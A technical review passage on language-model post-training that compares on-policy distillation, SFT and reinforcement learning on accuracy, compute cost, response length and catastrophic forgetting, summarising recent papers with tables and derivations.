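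Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, explain why the KL direction affects certainty. They prove that at a local optimum of forward KL,

$$\bar H(q)=\bar H(p)+\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where H is entropy and the bars denote averages over prefixes. A student that cannot match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher. Reverse KL has no such guarantee and usually lowers entropy. They conclude that the low entropy of on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL and not from the student's prefixes, which agrees with Zhao, Xin and colleagues' results. They also point out that the two KLs give nearly the same updates when the student is already close to the teacher. The choice between them should thus matter less for a student that can match its teacher.

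The KL direction mattered most once GRPO began. Accuracy fell in all eight runs that started from reverse-KL students and rose in seven of the eight that started from forward-KL students. After 4,096-token distillation, the reverse-KL students lost 4.9 points on average, while the forward-KL students gained 0.3. Zhao, Xin and colleagues attribute the decline to the reverse-KL students' lower entropy, which limits exploration. Low entropy can make responses nearly identical, which leaves GRPO little to compare, but this explains a plateau better than a decline. GRPO also cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, half the length of what these students wrote in tests, so the new limit may have caused part of the decline.

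GRPO nearly erased the benefit of student prefixes as well, shrinking their lead after long distillation from 3.55 points to 0.2. Piskorz and colleagues likewise report that the advantage on harder Countdown problems did not reliably persist through later training on outcome rewards. But GRPO added a lot of noise. The gap between the two students trained with student prefixes and forward KL on 4,096 tokens grew from 0.6 points before GRPO to 7.6 after it.

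Zhao, Xin and colleagues found two ways to limit the damage from reverse KL. The first mixes forward and reverse KL, with most of the weight on forward KL. This kept most of the accuracy and stabilized entropy and length. The second starts with short responses and lengthens them only while entropy stays above a threshold. With student prefixes and reverse KL, this schedule raised average accuracy from 36.4 to 40.0 for one teacher and from 36.6 to 40.2 for the other, and cut the average response from about 8,190 tokens to 2,700 or 2,800. Nearly all of the gain came from MATH500, but the schedule still mattered as much as the prefix source did at the same length.

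### Equal steps or equal computation?

These comparisons gave every method the same number of steps, but a step with student prefixes costs more. The student has to write new responses, and the teacher has to process them. With teacher prefixes, the program can collect the responses once, store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them. Zhao, Xin and colleagues estimated the cost per step for the 128-token runs with the smaller teacher and reverse KL, in trillions of operations:

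| | Stored teacher prefixes | Student prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Student writes responses | – | 7.7 |
| Teacher processes them | – | 53.1 |
| Student learns from them | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| **Total** | **23.2** | **84.0** |

A step with student prefixes takes 3.6 times as much computation as one with teacher prefixes, and teacher prefixes gave better results when total computation was equal. With teacher prefixes, the student reached 38–40% accuracy on MATH500 within 15,000 to 20,000 trillion operations. It needed substantially more with student prefixes.

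This estimate leaves out the computation needed to create the stored data. Writing a response takes about as much computation as processing it, so by the same accounting, the teacher would need about 53 trillion operations to write each batch. The total for the first use is then 76 trillion, only slightly below 84 trillion. Most of the saving in computation therefore comes from reusing the data, for example to train several students or try several settings.

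Storing the full probability distributions could also become a problem. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, they take up about 39 megabytes for a 128-token response and 1.2 gigabytes for a 4,096-token response. The researchers made the equal-computation comparison only at 128 tokens, where student prefixes had the smaller advantage, so it doesn't show which source takes less computation for long responses.

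### Fine-tuning on the model's own short solutions

Another way to isolate the data source is to keep the SFT loss and change only how often the model generates new training data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, using models that already reasoned well but at great length. In their method, on-policy SFT, the model writes eight solutions to each problem, then trains with the SFT loss on the correct ones that have at most 3,500 tokens before writing new solutions.

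The table compares it with two other methods by average accuracy and response length on five mathematics benchmarks. The models are versions of Qwen previously trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 10,178 | 73.3% | 8,199 |
| SFT on a fixed set of the model's own concise solutions | 55.6% | 7,892 | 71.6% | 8,089 |
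| ThinkPrune, reinforcement learning with a similar length limit | 56.8% | 2,806 | 69.7% | 4,188 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9% | 2,186 | 72.8% | 2,454 |

On-policy SFT shortened solutions by 70 to 80% with almost no change in accuracy, but the methods in the table also differ in how they select and weight solutions. In a closer comparison, Zhao, Chen and colleagues kept the same filter but renewed the data only after every 50 steps' worth of problems, for seven rounds. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions became modestly shorter and its accuracy dropped substantially. With fresh data, the same model's solutions shrank from 4,132 tokens to 1,178, while its accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.4%.

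They conclude that on-policy data is the main reason the method works. But the model wrote all the solutions in both versions, so the experiment tests how fresh the data must be, not whether the student or someone else should write it. The result contrasts with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that mathematics training tolerated data up to 99 updates old, and with Tang and colleagues' finding that timing mattered much less when the loss trained the model to copy the better of two responses. The difference may arise because this filter sets a fixed length limit. Fresh samples get shorter as the model's solutions do, while training on old ones pulls the model back towards its earlier length.

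### Why a filter is a reward

Zhao, Chen and colleagues call their method "reward-free" because its loss has the same form as ordinary SFT. If that were right, it would be strong evidence that on-policy data can replace a reward. But they derive the method from GRPO by removing its KL penalty and its comparison within groups, and by giving each response a reward R of 1 if it passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient of the expected reward is then

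$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = P(R=1)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,R=1\big].$$

The last expectation is the SFT gradient on the responses that passed. Filtering fresh samples and training on the ones that pass is therefore a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 or 0. In the earlier example, where two of eight rollouts reached 54, GRPO gave the correct rollouts an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. On-policy SFT gives them weights of 1 and 0. It doesn't explicitly penalize wrong answers, but it still uses the information about which answers were right.

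Consider what would happen without the filter. The model would copy every response it wrote, right or wrong, and the average gradient would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

On average, a model learns nothing from imitating its own unfiltered samples. Fresh samples may make the filter more effective, but only the filter trains the model to be correct and brief. The method therefore belongs with online reinforcement learning in the table from the first section, not with DAgger.

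Zhao, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier paper that makes the same general point, Qin and Springenberg's *Supervised fine tuning on curated data is reinforcement learning (and can be improved)* (2025). The point also applies to STaR and, in part, to Lauffer and colleagues' filtered corrections, although in their work the expert still chose the actions to copy.

### One-Token Rollout

*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also credits on-policy data with improving SFT, although its student never generates more than one token beyond the expert's text. At each prefix of an expert's solution, the student proposes 256 next tokens. Each proposal gets a reward of 1 if it matches the expert's token and −0.1 if it doesn't. The student then moves on to the next expert prefix, whatever it proposed.

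Five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 5,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The method's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 1.2 to 8.6 points higher than SFT's, and it also did better on average in programming and general reasoning. Training took about as long as SFT because the student didn't have to write full responses.

But this method doesn't address the mismatch behind compounding errors. After "17 × 6 =", the student may propose "112" and receive a small penalty, but it never has to continue from "112" because every prefix still comes from the expert. The closest match in Zhao, Xin and colleagues' experiment is teacher prefixes with reverse KL, which also beat teacher prefixes with forward KL.

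The mathematics suggests a different explanation for the gain. Write v\* for the expert's token and β for the reward for a wrong proposal. If the proposals come from the student's own distribution q, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}\big[R(v)\,\nabla\log q(v\mid s)\big]=(1-\beta)\,q(v^*\mid s)\,\nabla\log q(v^*\mid s).$$

SFT would use ∇ log q(v\*|s) alone. The method therefore amounts to SFT with each expert token weighted by the probability the student already assigns it. A token with probability 0.5 counts 50 times as much as one with probability 0.01. Setting β to −0.1 instead of 0 only makes the average update 10% larger. In practice, the proposals come from a slightly flattened version of the student's distribution, so this is an approximation.

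Ming and colleagues tested the method without its penalty (β = 0), which they note makes it equivalent to an existing way of reweighting SFT. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.0% accuracy with SFT and 45.6% with the method, both with and without the penalty. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 34.5% with SFT, 35.3% without the penalty and 35.8% with it. The penalty did raise Qwen3-4B's general reasoning score from 30.6% to 31.6%. In mathematics, most of the improvement over SFT came from giving less weight to expert tokens the student found unlikely, while the source of the prefixes stayed the same.

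## Does on-policy data also explain why reinforcement learning preserves other skills?

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model trained by imitation may therefore fall behind partly because it loses skills it already had. Models trained by SFT usually forget more than models trained by reinforcement learning, and two influential studies attribute this to on-policy data. Later experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from the learning rate.

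### What a new skill costs elsewhere

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) trained four Llama and Qwen chat models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on three separate tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and playing the arithmetic game Countdown. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows results for the two larger models. Each cell gives the change in accuracy on the trained task, then the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points.

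| Model | Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 8B | REINFORCE | +17.8 / −7.7 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen 7B | REINFORCE | +5.7 / −2.9 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +11.9 / +0.1 |
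| Qwen 7B | GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

SFT always lowered the models' performance on other tasks, while GRPO changed those scores by half a point or less in five of six cases. On Countdown, the models also learned far more from GRPO than from SFT, so learning less doesn't explain why they kept their old skills.

The lost skills may not be entirely gone. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, the test of chat responses, fell from 41.6% to zero. The model had probably stopped answering in a suitable form, rather than lost everything it knew. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) likewise found that most of the damage from fine-tuning appeared on tests where the model has to write a response, while scores on tests with fixed answer options stayed fairly stable.

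### Which part of reinforcement learning protects old skills?

The KL penalty doesn't seem to explain why GRPO preserves other skills. GRPO usually includes this penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, but when Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance between gains and losses was about the same, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

They tested whether the low forgetting came from GRPO's advantage estimate, which compares each response with others in its group, by using REINFORCE, an older algorithm without that estimate. REINFORCE usually taught the target task less well but still caused little forgetting. Its smaller gains could explain some of that, since a model that barely changes will forget little. But they can't explain the Qwen result on Countdown, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and lost nothing on other tasks.

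A third possibility is that learning from wrong answers protects old skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this on chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO, which learns from wrong answers, and a version of REINFORCE that ignores them used fresh samples from the model. SFT and SimPO, a preference method that also trains against wrong answers, used fixed data. The two on-policy methods had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, and SimPO's trade-off resembled SFT's, so wrong answers made little difference.

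The answers also had to come from a fairly recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues tried Self-SFT, which trains a model on correct answers it wrote before training began. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it was trained on the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. In Iterative-SFT, the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. The two Qwen models trained this way matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task, with little or no forgetting.

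Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT use the same loss and the same filter for correct answers, and both train on data the model generated itself, so comparing them gives good evidence that renewing the data helps. Renewing it once per pass was enough, much as preference training still worked with moderately old samples.

### A distribution with two peaks

These results seem to conflict with the usual account of KL. SFT minimizes forward KL, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL, which can stay low even when the model leaves out part of the target. We might therefore expect reinforcement learning to lose old behaviour more readily than SFT.

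Chen and colleagues studied this with a simple simulation in which the target distribution has a large peak for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. A model that can represent only one peak has to leave the old one to reach the new one. By the time it overlapped with 90% of the new peak, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Forgetting was slightly worse under reverse KL, as the usual account predicts.

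A language model has many skills, so the next experiment used a model with two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a spare one some distance from the new task. Reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one almost intact. Forward KL took probability from the old peak, and overlap there fell by 0.12. But reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was further from the spare peak.

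The simulation gives reverse KL an advantage by drawing the samples for forward KL only from the new peak. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar model with two peaks. If all the data come from the new task, the best fit gives the old peak no weight. If a fraction λ of the data repeats old behaviour, the best fit gives the old peak a weight of λ. The target for reverse KL already contains the old behaviour, so part of reverse KL's advantage comes from the target rather than the direction of the KL.

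That target also exists only because of the KL penalty. Since GRPO preserved other skills without the penalty, the simulation can't fully explain the experiments.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal offer an explanation that doesn't need a penalty. Most tasks have many good solutions, and they argue that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.3 and by method B with probability 0.1, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. Any policy that uses only A and B earns the full reward. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the trained one. Keeping the two methods in their original proportions, 0.75 and 0.25, gives the smallest possible divergence from the start:

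$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.3}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.1}=0.92.$$

If an expert always uses method B, SFT moves the model towards a policy whose divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both policies are always right, but the SFT policy is much further from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest to where it started, under idealized assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet.

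They then tested whether this divergence predicts forgetting. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothes and to tell odd from even handwritten digits, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. Then they trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothes. A single curve based on KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and reinforcement learning. Measures based on changes in the network's weights accounted for 34 to 58%. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, KL accounted for 71%.

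To test whether reinforcement learning was necessary, the researchers calculated the set of correct labels that minimized the divergence and trained a network on them with SFT. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

On this evidence, on-policy data is one way to keep the divergence small, and fixed data can do the same if the answers are close enough to the model's own. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a compatible result for language models. Its SFT data contained some tokens that the model considered unlikely because it put most of its probability on a different token. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting, although the data were still off-policy.

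### When a model copies itself

Self-SFT is a problem for this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers gives the distribution closest to that model among those that always succeed. Chen and colleagues collected their Self-SFT data this way, yet the models trained on it forgot a great deal. A target distribution close to the starting model is evidently not enough if training on a finite number of samples moves the model to a different distribution.

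Thinking Machines found the same problem in a simpler case. It sampled responses from Qwen3-32B to a broad set of chat prompts, then fine-tuned the same model on them without filtering them. The model's score on IFEval fell at every practical learning rate. On average, training on its own samples should not change a model, but each batch differs a little from the model's distribution, so it shifts the model slightly. Thinking Machines suggests that the fixed samples then become off-policy and the errors accumulate.

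But old samples can't be the whole problem, because they still represent the original model, and imitating them perfectly would restore it. Random differences between batches probably matter too, and a higher learning rate increases their effect.

Thinking Machines also tried to teach Qwen3-8B about the company's internal documents without the model losing its ability to follow instructions. To protect that ability, the company mixed chat responses written by the original Qwen3-8B into the training data.

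| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

No mixture kept the original 85%, not even one containing only chat responses. On-policy distillation recovered most of the lost performance, and the model's knowledge of the documents also improved. The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, so the training directly targeted the lost behaviour. The result shows that the behaviour was easy to restore, but not how much the on-policy data contributed, because the final stage also added training and changed the loss function.

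Divergence on the new task is also a less reliable predictor of forgetting than the digit experiment suggests. Across Chen and colleagues' runs, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than one trained by SFT despite diverging more. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests a reason. It proves a limit on forgetting that depends on how much the model's behaviour has changed on the old task's prefixes, so a small change on the new task limits forgetting only if the two tasks have similar data.

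### The learning rate

Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both changed more than the data source when they compared SFT with reinforcement learning. Piskorz and colleagues came closer to isolating the data source in their distillation experiments, which also varied the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the teacher or the student had written the prefixes. When they tried more learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's prefixes forgot slightly less than students trained on their own in nearly every comparison. With forward KL, accuracy on the target task was almost as high at the low rate as at the higher one.

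The source of the prefixes did affect whether students picked up the teacher's habits. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained on their own prefixes with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English. All the other students switched almost completely to Spanish, including those trained on their own prefixes with forward KL.

Joshi and colleagues found that the learning rate matters just as much in ordinary SFT. They reran the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower rate, with Self-SFT, but although the model forgot less, it never reached the same target accuracy. Smaller batches may explain the difference, because they allow more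 updates in the same number of passes through the data.

Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with an on-policy method that uses no outcome reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, SDFT, and reported that models trained with it learned more and forgot less than those trained with SFT. In SDFT, the student writes a response, and a copy of the model with an expert's demonstration in its prompt acts as the teacher. Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task to the change on old ones. The table gives both changes for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

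| New task | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | +34.6 / −1.4 | +37.0 / −3.2 |
| Tool use | +28.5 / −2.7 | +28.5 / −2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | +23.3 / −9.9 | +26.7 / −5.4 |

SFT was about as good as SDFT on chemistry and tool use but clearly worse on the bar exam. SDFT also avoided severe forgetting over a wider range of learning rates. But with both methods, choosing settings by the new task alone could greatly increase forgetting for little extra gain. For SFT on chemistry, it added 2.2 points on the new task but lost another 7.1 points elsewhere.

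On-policy data thus seems to make training less sensitive to its settings, at least in SDFT, but it doesn't seem necessary for preserving other skills. Earlier comparisons probably overstated its effect by using learning rates that were too high for SFT. Nearly all this evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results could differ in much larger ones.

### Does SFT memorize?

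Researchers also dispute whether SFT causes a related loss, memorization, in which a model does well under the rules it trained on but badly when they change. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table gives results under the new rules for text-only and image versions of the tasks. The card-game figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps the model got right.

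| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% looks like forgetting. The model could already use the new directions before this training, and afterwards it probably kept answering with the old ones. The comparison also changed more than the data source, because during reinforcement learning a checking program reported errors to the model, which could then revise its answer.

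*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of this failure to the prompts. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore the rule and still fit the data perfectly. When the instructions varied during training, SFT generalized well to new ones. Adding worked reasoning to the answers helped on harder problems, such as larger puzzles and arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks, although the demonstrations were still off-policy.

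Other replies point to the quality of the data and the length of training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance in other subjects first fell and then recovered as SFT continued, so testing after a short run can make SFT look worse than it is. Verified solutions with long reasoning improved results across subjects, while poor solutions made them worse. Even the runs that improved reasoning made the models less safe.

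Forgetting also depends on how well the teacher suits the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Gemma model and a Qwen model on answers from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model forgot much more than the Qwen model, whose own behaviour was probably closer to the teacher's. After SFT, the Qwen model even did better on GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside its training tasks, than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

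None of these replies varies only the source of the prefixes, as Piskorz and colleagues did. In their experiments, students that had practised on Countdown puzzles with three numbers scored 10 to 15% higher on harder puzzles with four when they had trained on their own prefixes (on-policy data) instead of the teacher's.

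## When does copying another model's outputs work as well or better?

A student that learns from its own attempts often does no better than one that copies another model's outputs, which suggests that imitation doesn't fall behind only because someone else wrote the training data. Small models that copy a stronger model's written reasoning have repeatedly done better than the same models trained by reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation sometimes fails to improve a student or makes it worse.

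### One base model, trained both ways

The best-known comparison comes from DeepSeek, which developed the reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and added no reinforcement learning. It also trained the same base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems.

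| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The copying model scored higher on all four tests. Its lead on AIME was almost as large (83.3% to 60.0%) when each model was graded on its most common answer from 64 attempts, so greater consistency does not fully explain the lead.

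The comparison favors imitation, because R1 is about 20 times larger than the student and learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek limits its conclusion to small models, for which it considers distillation cheaper and better. It expects that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Later work suggests that poor tuning of the reinforcement learning run explains at most a small part of the gap. *DAPO* (2025) improved the algorithm and reached 50% on AIME 2024 from the same base model in half as many steps, but this was still more than 20 points below the imitating model.

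Imitation has also beaten reinforcement learning with far fewer than 800,000 samples. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 answer 920 old AIME problems once each, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on all the answers, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared this student with three published models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning.

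| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | – | 16.8% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| SFT on R1's answers | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 48.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 48.4% |

The student's training problems came from the same competition as two of the tests, which probably helped it, although some of the reinforcement learning datasets also contained old AIME problems. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the student led the best of the three by only 2.3 points. But it also solved a wider range of problems, with a Pass@8 of 74.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 53.4% for the best of the others.

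### Larger datasets and newer results

Since DeepSeek published these results, academic groups have built large public datasets for imitation. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million reasoning traces from the model QwQ-32B. It averaged 55.3 on twelve benchmarks, while two models of the same size trained by reinforcement learning averaged 52.9 and 51.6. Those two started from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 42.9. Reinforcement learning therefore improved an imitator by nine to ten points, but a model trained on a better imitation dataset scored slightly higher.

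Reinforcement learning after imitation can improve even smaller models, though early results suggested it added very little. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and found a robust improvement in only one, DeepScaleR. JustRL-1.5B, from late 2025, started from the same model and improved enough to serve as a teacher in experiments described below.

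Work from 2026 applies imitation to harder tests and to agents. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 448,000 answers, most of them written entirely by the teacher, gpt-oss-120b. In their own tests, it scored 83.3% on AIME 2025. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded attempts at computer tasks. The fine-tuned model averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks, compared with 22.8% for Qwen3-32B itself and 26.9% and 26.7% for two models trained from it by reinforcement learning.

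This lead is not a fair measure of the two methods, because the reinforcement learning models had trained on only 4,500 examples each. They came closer on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 39.4% and 42.2% against 54.0% for imitation. The experiments do show how much imitation depends on its data. Raoof and colleagues tried 95 sources of tasks, training the same 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 attempts from each. Depending on the source, the student solved between 0 and 32.3% of a 100-problem sample of SWE-bench Verified. By comparison, on-policy corrections raised the score on the full benchmark by about four points in Lauffer and colleagues' work. A researcher who compares reinforcement learning with one imitation dataset may be measuring the effect of the dataset chosen.

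Neither project found that the most capable model was always the best teacher. QwQ-32B taught better than R1, although R1 scored higher on the benchmarks. Guha and colleagues also tried many ways of discarding bad answers, and none helped significantly. Together with Hu and colleagues' unfiltered traces, this suggests that a student can learn a great deal from copying a good teacher, even if nobody checks whether each answer is right.

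### The support problem

A policy's support is the set of responses it gives a non-zero probability. In principle, a language model's support includes every possible text, but a response that is rare enough might as well be outside it. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the student writes. If a useful step has probability p in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

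$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Probability of the step | Chance of seeing it in 16 rollouts | Rollouts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | about 693,000 |

If a step has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a rollout, and each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, a model would have to generate about 7 billion tokens for an even chance of producing that step once. The step would then earn a reward only if the rest of the solution also worked. GRPO would give a single success among 16 rollouts a large advantage, +3.87, but such a group would almost never occur.

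When a teacher's solution contains a step the student would almost never generate, the student gets to train on that step the first time it sees the solution. The SFT update raises the logit of the teacher's token with a strength of one minus the student's probability for that token. For a one-in-a-million token, that strength is nearly 1, so a single example has close to the maximum effect.

Hu and colleagues found signs of this in the words their models used. "Wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" often mark a point where a solver doubts a step or changes approach. The untrained model almost never wrote them, and reinforcement learning barely changed that. The student that copied R1 used them often. When the researchers blocked these words, the student's accuracy fell but remained comparable, so it had learned more than just to use those words.

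Yan and colleagues report a related pattern, in which test results tended to be better when the teacher gave the training text high probability and the student gave it low probability. This seems to contradict Ming and colleagues, who improved SFT by giving less weight to tokens that were unlikely under the student. The teacher's confidence may explain the difference. If the teacher gives a token high probability, the token is probably needed, like "102" after "17 × 6 =". If the teacher could as easily have written something else, copying the token teaches the student only style.

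Sampling more varied answers from the teacher helped for a similar reason. Yan and colleagues compared two sets of 50,000 answers, one sampled at a low temperature, which favours the teacher's most likely words, and one at a higher temperature. The varied set was harder for the student to fit, but the student scored 4.2 points higher on AIME 2025 after training on it.

The support problem is less severe for on-policy distillation than for outcome rewards. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps in a row, and the student takes each with probability 0.01. An outcome reward appears only when the student takes all three, which happens about once in a million rollouts. A teacher that scores every token can reinforce the first step on its own, which occurs about once in 100 rollouts. Once the student takes that step regularly, the teacher can reinforce the second, and then the third. This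 no longer works if the student takes a single necessary step with a probability of only one in a million. Suppose the teacher gives that step a probability of 0.9 and everything else 0.1. Forward KL then pushes the step's logit up with a strength of 0.9, and reverse KL with a strength of 0.000016.

Many problems don't require a new step. Chaudhry's untrained model already solved 98% of the counting problems within 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning only had to make good solutions more frequent. This may also be why reinforcement learning scored higher than distillation in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where DAPO's model averaged 93.6% and a model distilled from R1 averaged 91.4% on three tests that were fairly easy for both models.

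### Text that anyone can reuse

Off-policy data also have the practical advantage of being reusable. DeepSeek used its 800,000 samples to train six models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whereas reinforcement learning would have needed new rollouts for each. In Zhao, Xin and colleagues' comparison at equal computation, stored teacher prefixes required less computation to supply than student prefixes because they could be reused. Off-policy data can also provide more training examples from a limited supply of problems. Guha and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, which enlarged their dataset at least sixteenfold and brought clear gains.

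Copying requires only the teacher's text, whereas standard on-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. Most companies do not reveal these probabilities for their best models, and the method becomes difficult when the two models divide text into tokens differently. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using only text from GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. The text consisted of Luna's actions and the short summaries of its reasoning that OpenAI provides. The student's score rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, another benchmark for agents.

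These successes are consistent with Foster and colleagues' theorem that enough demonstrations make interaction unnecessary if the student can represent the teacher. They also show why the source of the prefixes should be considered separately from the knowledge in the data. The student did not generate the prefixes in R1's traces, but the traces contain the results of a large reinforcement learning run that the student could not have carried out itself.

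### When a better teacher doesn't help

On-policy distillation takes its training data from the right source, the student itself, but it can still fail when the teacher is clearly stronger than the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on mathematics to find out why. They conclude that for distillation to succeed, the two models must have compatible "thinking patterns" and the teacher must know something the student hasn't already been taught.

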